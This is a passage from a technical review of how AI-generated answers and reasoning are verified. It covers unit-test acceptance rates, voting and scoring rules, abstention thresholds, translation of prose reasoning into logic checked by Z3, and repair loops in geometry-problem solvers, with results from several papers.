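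They also found that the share of wrong answers among those accepted rises with the number of attempts, although the tests stay the same. They attribute this to differences in difficulty among tasks, since most of the easy ones have already had a program accepted by the later attempts. In their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and the network solves them on 87% of attempts. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them on 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time. One that passes on the second attempt, after a rejection, is correct 58% of the time, and on the third, 42%.

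*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Human experts re-examined answers that a verifier had accepted and found more wrong ones among problems that had needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated this effect.

The limit doesn't apply if f is zero. Stroebl and colleagues make this exception for proof checkers, where a rejected proof only requires another attempt. PGPSNet-v2's checks are much more like the unit tests, because many wrong programs pass them.

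Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) turn this ceiling into a practical measure in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They define "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier. In the example above, that is about 8 points for the easier problem and 2 for the harder one. Across 144 pairs of solver and verifier, the measure was a good predictor of the improvement from actual resampling with up to ten attempts per problem. Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers, since a model that misreads a problem while solving it may well misread it again while checking.

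Iyengar found that f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, depends on the solver as well as on the verifier. HumanEval's ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the result of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to detect. For example, if 85% of a model's programs are correct and f is 0.31, only 5% of the programs that pass are wrong. If 10% are correct and f is 0.05, 31% of those that pass are wrong. A developer who replaces the solver should therefore measure f again.

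Adding more judges doesn't always help either. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised t from 0.931 to 0.955 but also raised f from 0.507 to 0.534, so t/f fell from 1.84 to 1.79. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls raised the share of right final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

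### Confidence, votes and learned scores

If the semantic check tests only value rules, these four programs for the chord problem could all survive. The confidences are invented:

| How the program finds half the chord | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gougu N1 V1 V0 (wrong) | 9.17 | 0.30 |
| Gougu N0 V1 V0 | 8 | 0.22 |
| Gougu V1 N0 V0 | 8 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean theorem | 8 | 0.03 |

PGPSNet-v2's rule returns 9.17. A majority vote, which returns the most common final answer among the surviving solutions, gives 8. The vote works here because correct methods lead to the same answer, while mistakes often lead to different ones.

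Voting works less well with beam search than with random sampling. In a random sample, a probable answer turns up often, so the count reflects the network's confidence. Beam search lists each program once, however probable it is, and an answer can get extra votes just because the operands in its program can be swapped. Adding up the confidences for each answer avoids this. In the table, 8 gets 0.35 and 9.17 gets 0.30. Voting also takes no account of the reasoning, so the program that reaches 8 by adding 3 and 5 would count in favour of the right answer. Zhang and colleagues report no test of voting.

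The best evidence on these rules comes from language models that write solutions in prose. The experiments below apply the rules to all of a model's candidates, without first removing any by symbolic checks, so the differences between rules might be smaller or larger among solutions that survive such checks.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared the rules directly. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a much smaller network, trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones, gave each a score. The table shows the percentage of right answers on three sets of mathematics problems, two of them from the American competition AIME, and on GPQA:

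| Selection rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution, no selection | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Average score with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On all three mathematics sets, picking the highest-scoring solution did worse than voting. With 32 solutions, there is a good chance that at least one wrong solution gets a very high score, and one such error is enough to make this rule fail. The penalty in the last row guards against that. It subtracts 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1) from the average score of an answer that n of the N solutions share. With N = 32, an answer that appears once loses 0.87, while one that appears ten times loses 0.16.

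Weighting the vote improves the result, and the scoring it requires added only about 2% to the compute used to generate the solutions. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) also found that, on AIME 2024, weighted votes beat both majority votes and choosing the highest-scoring solution once there were at least eight solutions. PGPSNet-v2's rule resembles the "highest score" row, except that its score is the network's own confidence and the checks have already removed some of the wrong candidates.

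How well a learned score works depends heavily on the subject. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and reward models (networks trained to rate answers). Picking the highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

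A system can also choose the solution that the most verifiers approve. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) used language models as the verifiers, which checked different aspects of each solution, such as its logic or its units. They compared this method with a majority vote and a reward model for eight solvers on four sets of questions, with 16 candidate solutions each time. Counting approvals was best or tied for best in 23 of the 32 comparisons. The majority vote won outright in four, all with GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini as the solver. Each set had only 100 to 300 questions, so many of the differences are too small to show which method is better.

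Majority voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. Iyengar shows that voting over Llama-3-8B's solutions to competition mathematics problems levels off near 43% accuracy, even though 98% of the problems had a correct answer among the samples. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting over 64 answers to hard science questions raised a Llama model's accuracy from 25.2% to 30.5% but left a Qwen model's at 31.8%.

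Selection can also miss the right answer when there are only a few to choose from. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, sampled five answers to each question in a test of everyday knowledge. The majority vote was right on 78.4% of questions, while at least one of the five answers was right on 85.2%.

One compromise keeps the majority answer unless there is strong evidence against it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested this on 150 questions. Overriding the vote only when programs unanimously supported another answer raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Overriding it when a verifier's support passed a threshold raised accuracy by 4.9 points, but the same rule had lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on the development questions.

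### Declining to answer

None of these rules helps if every survivor is wrong. A system that can decline needs some estimate p of the chance that its chosen answer is right. If a right answer gains 1, a wrong one loses C and declining scores 0, answering is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p)·C > 0, or p > C / (1 + C)

The threshold is 50% for C = 1 and 80% for C = 4. If the system picks a survivor at random, the shares calculated above imply that it should answer the easier problem at C = 1 but not at C = 4, and should decline the harder one in both cases. Stroebl and colleagues got similar results with their programming tasks. At C = 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for each of four models, and when C was high enough, the best limit was zero.

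Completion accuracy sets C to 0, so a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. A solver built to maximise this metric should therefore never decline to answer. Even when no candidate survives, returning a rejected one can raise the score but not lower it. The gain is small, though, because with t = 0.98 and f = 0.7, about 9% of the rejected candidates for the easier problem are right, and 0.3% of those for the harder one.

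A fallback matters more when the verifier rejects many right answers. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in real software, a system that proposed one fix per fault solved 32.5% of the tasks. When it discarded fixes that a language model rated below 0.5, it solved 25.1%, because it had no other fix to submit. Lu and colleagues avoided this loss by keeping the last attempt if the verifier rejected all ten attempts.

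In practice, a system has to estimate p from signals such as agreement among the survivors. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares that signal with a verifier that checks a solution's steps and either certifies the answer or declines. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers it certified were right (88%). A vote among eight solutions, answering about as selectively, was right on 29 of 35 (83%). The difference is one or two problems in 35. The verifier used about 45,000 output tokens per problem and a single solution about 5,000, so the eight solutions used a similar number. Counting the verifier's input as well, the same budget would have covered 19 solutions.

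Agreement is also weak evidence when few candidates are left. In the same experiments, a rule of answering only when all readable solutions agreed selected 41 problems, but on two of them only three or four of the 30 solutions had a readable answer. A strict verifier can cause the same problem. If it rejects nine of PGPSNet-v2's ten candidates, the remaining one counts as unanimous only because there are no others to compare it with.

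Declining early can also save computation for other problems. In the tests in *Give Up to Get More* (2026), problems with low pass rates led to longer outputs, so shifting attempts to more solvable problems also reduced the number of tokens.

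## Applying the checks to reasoning written in ordinary language

Unlike PGPSNet-v2, most language models write their solutions in prose. A solution to the chord problem might read: "The radius is 3 + 2 = 5. Half the chord is √(5² − 3²) = 4, so BD is 8." Another language model usually has to translate these sentences into steps that a program can check, and the translation can be wrong.

Suppose the solver had written √(5² − 2²), using EC instead of CA. A translator that expects the usual formula might write 3 in place of 2, and the checks would then pass a solution the solver never gave. A translator might also garble a correct sentence, and the checks would reject it. The checks run only on the translation, so they can't detect either translation error.

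### From prose to a checkable trace

*VeryTrace* splits the translation into two calls to a language model. The first call reads only the problem and extracts its context: the given facts, background assumptions, starting values, constraints and goal. The second reads the problem, the context and the prose solution, and writes the steps. In a single call, the model might leave out a constraint that the solution breaks, which would hide the error. The split reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The instructions for the second call tell the model to add any further assumptions it finds in the solution, so a false assumption can still enter the context.

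For the chord problem, the result could look like this:

| Step | Type | Claim | Depends on | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | compute | EA = CA + EC = 5 | the given lengths | program |
| 2 | deduce | AD = 5, because AD and EA are radii | A is the centre; step 1 | model |
| 3 | deduce | triangle ACD has a right angle at C | BD ⊥ EA | model |
| 4 | compute | CD = √(AD² − CA²) = 4 | steps 2 and 3 | program |
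| 5 | deduce | C is the midpoint of BD | A is the centre; BD ⊥ EA | model |
| 6 | compute | BD = 2 × CD = 8 | steps 4 and 5 | program |
| 7 | conclude | the chord is 8 long | step 6 | model |

This version includes the reasons that PGPSNet's program leaves out, such as the equality of the radii. The verifier then runs four groups of checks:

1. **Structure.** A program tests the required fields and the references between steps.
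2. **Constraints.** Some constraints must hold after every step, for example that a robot never enters a certain square. Others apply only at the end. A program tests any constraint written as a formula, such as "position ≠ [2, 3]", and a language model judges the rest.
3. **Steps.** A program recalculates each computation from the current values and compares the result with the stated one. For each deduction, a model receives the premises, the named rule and the claim, and judges whether the claim follows. The rules are modus ponens (from "if A then B" and A, infer B), conjunction, transitivity, and a catch-all called "direct".
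4. **Conclusion.** A model judges whether the final answer follows from the earlier claims, which it must assume are correct.

The published algorithm runs all four groups without stopping early, then sends the errors back to the solver, which can revise its solution.

Recalculation can miss a step that uses the wrong quantity. If step 4 were "CD = √(AD² − EC²) = 4.58", the arithmetic would be right and the step would pass. A model would examine the choice of EC only if the trace also stated it as a deduction, and the final check treats earlier claims as true. This mistake, which also passes PGPSNet-v2's value rules, can therefore go undetected.

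### How much the program checks add

*VeryTrace* tests its system on 30 problems from the mathematics competition AIME 2025, 300 tasks in which a robot must cross a grid, and CLUTRR questions about family relationships in short stories. The solver could revise a rejected solution up to five times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or successful plans for the solver alone, Chain-of-Verification, in which the solver generates and answers its own checking questions, and the full system.

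| Solver | Method | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | Family relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | alone | 3.3 | 8.7 | 36.7 |
| | Chain-of-Verification | 3.3 | 13.7 | 44.0 |
| | *VeryTrace* | 26.7 | 36.3 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | alone | 53.3 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| | Chain-of-Verification | 73.3 | 50.0 | 32.7 |
| | *VeryTrace* | 80.0 | 78.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | alone | 83.3 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
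| | Chain-of-Verification | 86.7 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| | *VeryTrace* | 90.0 | 89.3 | 70.0 |

Qwen3-Next Thinking did all the translating and judging, whichever model solved the problems. The gains for the two weaker solvers may therefore come partly from a stronger model's feedback. When Qwen3-Next Thinking was also the solver, the only large advantage over Chain-of-Verification was in robot planning. The difference on AIME was a single problem, and there was no gain on family relations.

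Programs handled the largest share of the checks in the planning tasks, with 62% to 71% of the computation checks and 36% to 43% of the constraint checks. On family relations, they handled about 3% of the computation checks and 1% of the constraint checks. When a model took over the programs' work, success fell from 91% to 84% on medium-sized grids and from 82% to 77% on large ones, but rose from 98% to 99% on small ones. AIME accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, the solver's score without any verification, but that is a difference of only two problems.

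A similar test compared the two-call translation with a single call. Using two calls raised success on small grids from 88.4% to 94.7% and increased the number of AIME problems solved by one, but lowered accuracy on family relations by 1.3 points. Stories about relatives contain few explicit constraints, so searching for constraints separately may mostly add noise.

In one experiment without any repair, the verifier accepted 88.6% of the correct solutions to school word problems from the ProcessBench collection and 9.7% of the incorrect ones. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about nine, compared with 1.4 in the PGPSNet-v2 illustration above. The problems are easy and mostly involve simple arithmetic, which suits a program that recalculates every step.

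The evidence on the quality of the translations is weaker. A language model rated 400 planning translations for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 where the verifier's verdict was right and 7.55 where it was wrong. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and the ratings themselves come from a model, so it is little help in estimating how often a bad translation causes a bad verdict.

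### Testing a deduction with a solver

In *VeryTrace*, a model still judges every deduction. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses Z3 for this, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. A language model first translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language with names for things, properties and relations, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists".

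Let K be the formulas accepted so far and F the formula for the new step. Z3 runs two tests:

K contradicts F if K and F cannot all be true together

K entails F if K and "not F" cannot all be true together

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The first step of the reasoning states that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The second states that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023:

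age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

The translator's vocabulary does not yet include "age", so its first attempt fails. It adds the word and tries again. Z3 then finds that K neither contradicts nor entails the formula, because K contains a birth year but no rule that connects birth years to ages.

In that case, a language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common knowledge. Here it proposes that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year:

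for all x and y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

The premise is consistent with K, and 2023 − 2005 = 18, so the step now follows. The system adds both the premise and the step to K. A second model can also judge whether each new premise is acceptable.

A step that fails gets one of three labels:

- **Untranslatable.** The logic can't express the step. In a tax law problem, the solver wrote that "there might be jurisdictional implications", which states a possibility and not a fact.
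- **Contradictory.** The step conflicts with K. In a biomedical answer, an early step stated that certain channels in cell membranes admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons. A later step sent much heavier drug molecules through them.
- **Ungrounded.** The system can't find premises that would make the step follow. In a puzzle about animals, the solver claimed that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of one animal eating another.

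The boundary between the last two labels is not always clear. The animal puzzle also states that the rabbit eats the dog, which contradicts the solver's claim, but the system called the claim ungrounded because nothing had yet added that sentence to K. The paper's main example also seems to contain a mistake. Feng and colleagues write that "Charlie is at most 15" would count as a contradiction, but a ten-year-old is both at most 15 and at most 18. With the premise above, Z3 would find the claim unsupported, not contradictory. The step fails either way, but a solver revising it would get a misleading reason.

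Feng and colleagues tested the system on ProofWriter (artificial logic puzzles), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA (tax law), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, as both solver and translator. The last two rows of the table follow from the paper's other figures:

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that pass | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers among those that pass | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
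| Right answers among all solutions | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Share of right answers that pass | 56% | 26% | 17% |
| Share of wrong answers that pass | 11% | 21% | 10% |

On the logic puzzles, a right answer is five times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so passing is informative. On the biomedical questions, it is only about 1.2 times as likely, so a pass adds little confidence. Some right answers deserve rejection because the solver reached them by bad reasoning. But a verifier that rejects at least three-quarters of the right answers in medicine and law can support only a small part of a system's output.

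### Premises that the text leaves out

Prose leaves out much of what a proof needs. Without the search for missing premises, only 3.3% of the ProofWriter solutions, 2.9% of the BioASQ solutions and 0.6% of the SARA solutions passed. So almost every pass depends on premises that a language model supplied.

This creates a loophole, because a model asked to justify a step can always propose the step itself as a premise. In the example about Charlie, the premise for the first step is identical to the step, which is harmless because the question states it. Feng and colleagues asked a language model to judge the quality of added premises in general. It rated 87% to 96% of the premises from documents as well supported and 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones as acceptable, so a solution with several added premises may still include a bad one.

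*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) describes a similar system with two tests against such loopholes. One rejects a translation if its premises contradict each other, because contradictory premises entail everything, including the step. The other rejects a translation if the conclusion appears among the definitions or "common knowledge" that the model added. The second test found no cases in the paper's experiments, but it checks only for the conclusion itself and would miss a premise equivalent to it but worded differently.

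Pei and colleagues also compared the system's verdicts with human labels for reasoning that language models had written about everyday facts. With GPT-4o as the translator, adding common-knowledge premises raised agreement from 50.8% to 59.2% on one set of questions and from 70.0% to 74.2% on another. On ProofWriter, where the text contains everything a proof needs, adding them lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 89.5%, mainly because more of the translations failed to run.

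GPT-4o's own verdicts sometimes matched the human labels more often than the solver's did. On the first set of everyday questions, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with the labels 79.2% of the time, compared with 59.2% for translation and Z3. On the second set, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed only 55.0% of the time.

### Training on solutions that pass

A verifier that doesn't need the right answer can select training examples for problems that have no answer key. Feng and colleagues used theirs to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One version learned from randomly selected solutions and another only from solutions that had passed. A third started from the second and then learned from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one that had passed and one that had failed. This technique, direct preference optimization, makes the passing solution more probable relative to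 the failing one.

| Training | BioASQ: right answers | BioASQ: solutions that pass | ProofWriter: right answers | ProofWriter: solutions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 22.8% | 47.5% | 21.8% |
| Random solutions | 78.5% | 22.9% | 47.3% | 24.6% |
| Solutions that passed | 79.7% | 22.9% | 51.1% | 23.2% |
| Solutions that passed, then pairs | 79.4% | 26.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% |

Selecting training solutions by verification instead of at random raised accuracy by 1.2 points on BioASQ and 3.8 on ProofWriter. With 340 and 400 test questions, that is about 4 and 15 more right answers, so only the ProofWriter gain is large enough to take seriously. That gain may just reflect more correct answers in the training data, since 94% of the ProofWriter solutions that pass verification have the right answer, compared with 76% of all ProofWriter solutions.

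Training on pairs, by contrast, made solutions pass about four points more often on both sets but changed accuracy by less than one point. When the original solver was instead given its failed checks and revised its reasoning, without training, pass rates rose by 8 to 15 points, while accuracy moved by less than 2 points in either direction. The revised reasoning may well be clearer, but a higher pass rate alone doesn't mean that a model solves more problems.

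### Checking steps against documents

For questions about facts, a step can be logical and still disagree with the documents. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, study "multi-hop" questions, which need facts from several passages. They require each step to state a single triple, made up of two things and the relation between them. To find out whether the Finnish comedy *Koeputkiaikuinen ja Simon enkelit* or *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* has the older director, the solver needs four triples:

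- (*Koeputkiaikuinen ja Simon enkelit*, directed by, Spede Pasanen)
- (Spede Pasanen, born in, 1930)
- (*Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, directed by, Steven Spielberg)
- (Steven Spielberg, born in, 1946)

Each triple has the form of one entry in a knowledge graph, so a checker needs to confirm only one fact at a time. Kwon and colleagues trained a language model with eight billion parameters to do this by reading the passages, rather than having a program look up the fact. The model judges each step as soon as the solver writes it.

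The model checks for errors in a fixed order, starting with structural problems such as repeated or irrelevant steps. It then checks whether the passages support the entities and the relation in the triple, whether any inference is valid, and whether the final answer follows from the path. PGPSNet-v2 similarly checks form before meaning, but here one model does all the checking. If a step fails, the solver receives a diagnosis and advice on what to write instead, and can try again up to three times.

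The main test used five solvers and 1,000 questions from each of three collections. Average accuracy was 76.7% without verification, 75.2% when the solvers checked their own steps, and 85.6% with the separate verifier. The improvement was largest on MuSiQue, the hardest collection, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 75.6%. Two stronger solvers, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, gained about three points each in a smaller test, though GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 82% to 80%.

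It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from checking. With Gemma 3 12B as the solver, accuracy was 77.8% without the verifier, 81.9% when the verifier only explained each error, and 85.5% when it only gave advice on the next step. The five solvers scored between 66.6% and 80.7% on their own, but all scored between 84% and 86% with the verifier. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works with any solver, but it could equally mean that the verifier, which has read the same passages, does much of the solving.

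The choice of questions may favour the method too. Before the tests, a larger language model extracted triples from the passages and searched for a path to the official answer. Questions without such a path, between 3% and 14% of each collection, were excluded. Some of these were faulty. For example, the passages for one question describe the director of the film *3000 Nights* as Palestinian, but the official answer is "Lebanon". Others, including the question about the two film directors, were wrongly flagged. A model had already managed to express the remaining questions in triples, so accuracy on the full collections could be lower.

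In another experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage and trained the verifier to write a search query when evidence was missing. Accuracy was 44.9% without a search and 85.8% with one. Searching means the verifier doesn't have to treat an absent fact as either false or unknown, as long as the fact is in the searchable collection.

### How often a failed check means a wrong step

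The most detailed evidence on translating reasoning into formulas comes from reasoning that people wrote. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) examined P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems with step-by-step solutions. Each step cites the premises or earlier steps it relies on. The problems come with formulas for their premises and conclusions, but the steps are only in English, so Ansari and Liza used a language model, o3-mini, to translate them. They instructed it to preserve mistakes, so that a wrong step would become a wrong formula.

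Z3 then tested whether each step follows from what it cites. The 1,514 steps divide like this:

| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| No usable translation | 143 |
| Stopped before the solver, mostly because a cited step was missing | 66 |
| Follows from the cited support | 1,075 |
| Does not follow from the cited support | 230 |

Of the 230 steps that failed, 191 do follow from the full list of premises. Typically, the step doesn't cite a premise it needs. For example, one step concludes that some German politician belonged to two parliaments, but it cites only the sentence about the parliaments, not the one that says Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician.

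Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 by hand and found three causes:

- In 21 cases, the writer's reasoning was wrong. From the premise that a Harry Styles song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century, one writer inferred that it is neither. Only one of the two has to be false.
- In 11 cases, the translation was wrong. The problem's formulas treat "Wildfeed" as a property that something can have, but the translator treated it as the name of an object.
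- In 7 cases, the formulas supplied with the problem were wrong. The text calls Bob a businessman, but the formula says only that he is a business person, which in that problem could also mean a businesswoman.

Only 21 of the 230 failed checks, or 9%, came from a claim that was itself wrong. Whether the 191 others count as false rejections depends on what the checks are for. A proof that cites the wrong premises has a real gap, but the failure rate would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether the claims are true.

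To check for the opposite error, Ansari and Liza compared 50 of the 1,075 successful steps with their translations. They judged 46 (92%) faithful, though with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from 81% to 97%. Three of the four unfaithful translations claimed more than the original sentence. The original steps still follow, because premises that support the stronger claim also support the weaker one, but a later step could rely on something the writer never said. The fourth translation confused a property with a name, which may be why the step passed.

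These results come from the cleaner part of the collection, and only 386 of the original 871 solutions entered the main test. Ansari and Liza set aside problems with unreadable formulas, which left 763. In 354 of those, the formulas for the premises did not establish the official answer. The causes they could identify included different names for the same property.

### Testing a translation on examples

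In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025), Raza and Milic-Frayling automate the practice of testing a formula on simple cases. For each constraint in a problem, a language model writes one example that satisfies it and one that breaks it. Z3 then checks whether the constraint's formula allows the first and rules out the second.

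One of their problems, from an American law school admission test, states that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. The correct formula begins with "for all types", but a translator might write "there exists a type of machine that Stacy and Yolanda do not both repair". The good example, in which Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions, fits both versions. In the bad example, both repair televisions, which violates the statement. The wrong formula allows this because there could be another type that they don't both repair, so the test exposes the mistake.

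The same test would work on the chord problem. Suppose a translator expressed "C is the midpoint of BD" as BC + CD = BD. Lengths of 4, 4 and 8 satisfy the formula, as they should. But so do 3, 5 and 8, even though C is not the midpoint in that case.

Raza and Milic-Frayling used the test on translations of whole problems, which Z3 then solved. With GPT-4 as the translator, every answer that passed was correct on five collections of logic problems, after the researchers had corrected some wrong official answers. The share of problems that passed ranged from 75.2% on ProofWriter to 21.7% on the law school test. Only about 50 problems passed on the law school test, so a true error rate of a few per cent could easily have gone undetected. Still, overall accuracy on that test was 71.3%, so passing was far more informative than it was for VeriCoT's biomedical answers.

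In a sample of problems that had not passed, the translation was wrong in about three-quarters, and sometimes the example was wrong too. In 10%, only the example was wrong, which made a correct translation fail. The remaining 13% broke general rules about how to write a translation.

GPT-3.5, a much weaker translator, passed the test on few problems, and the test missed some of its mistakes. In one case, it used a single property for both "nice" and "kind", and neither example involved someone who was one but not the other. More examples would help with this kind of mistake, but they would help less when the model makes the same mistake in both the formula and the example, as when it translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet". Since the examples come from the constraints in the translation, they can't reveal a constraint that the translator left out.

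### Structured prose instead of logic

Some reasoning is too advanced to translate into formal logic with reasonable effort, because the formal libraries lack the necessary definitions. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) keep such proofs in English but have a language model divide them into short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model can compare the reorganised proof with the original and correct any differences. It then judges each module separately, assuming that any modules its argument relies on are correct.

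Checking reasoning written in ordinary language gives up the certainty of a symbolic check but keeps the explicit premises. In one Olympiad proof, an early lemma shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later module wrongly takes the lemma to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The lemma allows the set to contain both 1 and −2, but the later claim does not. The model caught the mistake when given the two statements side by side.

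Barkallah and colleagues compared the modular method with a model that reads the whole proof at once. On 200 solutions to competition problems, both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with errors that their authors had later acknowledged, it also found more of the errors. The advantage on long papers is consistent with the purpose of the modules, since the amount of text in each judgment did not grow with the length of the proof.

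## Using failed checks to repair solutions and to train the model

When PGPSNet-v2's verifier drops a candidate program, it also discards the reason for the failure. If the program contains "Gougu N0 V1", the reason is a missing operand. A network that received this information could add V0 and keep the other steps, which may all be correct.

Several systems from 2026 use the reason a check failed. A repair loop sends the reason back to the model so it can correct its output and try again. Reward-based training turns the result of each check into a number and uses it to adjust the model's weights, which affects how the model handles every later problem.

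Both methods also depend more on the checks being accurate. PGPSNet-v2's network generates its candidates without feedback from the verifier. In a repair loop or in training, however, the output keeps changing until it passes the checks, and the process then ends even if the output is wrong.

### Repairing the description of a figure

Li and colleagues' SD-GPS uses a small multimodal model, QwenVL3-2B, to read the diagram and text and write a formal description of the problem. A symbolic solver, not the model, then searches for the answer with its own library of theorems. The parser described earlier checks the form of the description, and the solver tries to build a consistent set of facts from it.

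If either stage fails, the model receives a message that identifies the error, such as an undefined name, a contradiction or a timeout. It can then rewrite the description at most twice. SD-GPS accepts an answer only if the solver derived it from a description that runs. Otherwise it leaves the problem unsolved.

Suppose the figure in the chord problem also had the label EA = 5, and the model misread CA = 3 as CA = 8. The parts of EA would then add up to 10, which contradicts the label. The model could remove the contradiction by changing CA back to 3, but it could also change EA to 10. The second repair would give a chord of 12, and the solver would accept this answer because the description would be consistent. In the actual problem EA has no label, so the misreading would cause no contradiction and trigger no repair.

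Li and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on the 601 test problems of Geometry3K. They also grouped the problems by how many of the diagram's points the text names:

| Version | Text names every point (142) | Diagram has further points (262) | Other problems (197) | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 87.2% | 73.7% | 67.2% | 74.9% |
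| With solver rewards in training | 90.8% | 77.1% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| With repair | 94.3% | 84.3% | 77.7% | 84.5% |
| With proposed lemmas | | | | 86.4% |

The solver rewards added about 28 right answers, repair added 30 and lemmas added 11. Repair helped most when the text left out some of the points. But supervised training on correct descriptions helped far more than any of the feedback. Without that training, the same model produced a description that led to the right answer on only 0.3% of problems.

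Larger models also struggled with the formal language. Kimi-K2.5 answered 82.9% of the problems correctly when it solved them directly, but only 28.5% when it wrote descriptions for SD-GPS's solver. A high failure rate at this stage may therefore be due more to unfamiliar notation than to weak geometry skills.

### Proposing a missing lemma

The solver can also get stuck on a correct description. In the chord problem, it might find that CD = 4 but have no theorem that a radius perpendicular to a chord bisects it. SD-GPS then gives a language model a summary of the known facts, the open goals and the theorems that failed to match. The model proposes lemmas, each with a type, premises, a conclusion, the objects involved and a short rationale. A lemma must pass four tests:

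1. It is well typed and refers only to objects in the description, apart from small constructions that some lemma types allow.
2. It applies to the facts the solver has at that point.
3. The solver can verify its conclusion from admissible premises.
4. It brings the solver closer to one of its open goals.

For the chord, the model could propose that BC = CD and add the line AB. Triangles ABC and ADC have right angles at C, share side AC, and have radii as hypotenuses, so the solver can verify the lemma. The proposal that BC = CA would fail the third test. The statement that the circle's circumference is 10π is true, but it would fail the fourth test because it does not help find BD.

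The system uses an accepted lemma only for the current problem and never adds it to the permanent library. This keeps a mistake in the verifier from spreading to other problems, but the system has to rediscover a useful lemma each time it is needed.

The verification requirement may explain why lemmas added only 1.9 points. The solver can accept only what it can prove, so the proposed lemmas mostly help it find proofs its search had missed. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from a stronger model, because the paper's main text says QwenVL3-2B proposes the lemmas, while the appendix names Qwen3.6-Plus.

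### Correcting conflicts and adding hypotheses

*BiNSGPS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses feedback more freely than SD-GPS, which appeared in the same month, June 2026. A large multimodal model, called the adviser, works with a symbolic solver. A specialised network first extracts the points, lines and circles from the diagram, with precision and recall above 99%, and the adviser adds the facts given in the text.

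The adviser's task depends on how the solver fails. If the solver finds a conflict, the adviser can change or delete facts but not add any. The adviser treats the objects and positions from the specialised network as fixed, which rules out some convenient but wrong repairs. If the solver gets stuck, the adviser can add hypotheses, but it must write out its reasoning first. A filter rejects statements that use unknown predicates or refer to points or circles that do not exist.

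In one problem, the initial description gave the corners of a rhombus as A, B, C and D, although B was the point where its diagonals crossed. The solver failed when it tried to apply the theorem that the diagonals bisect each other. The adviser corrected the corners to A, E, D and C, and the solver found the area, 168.

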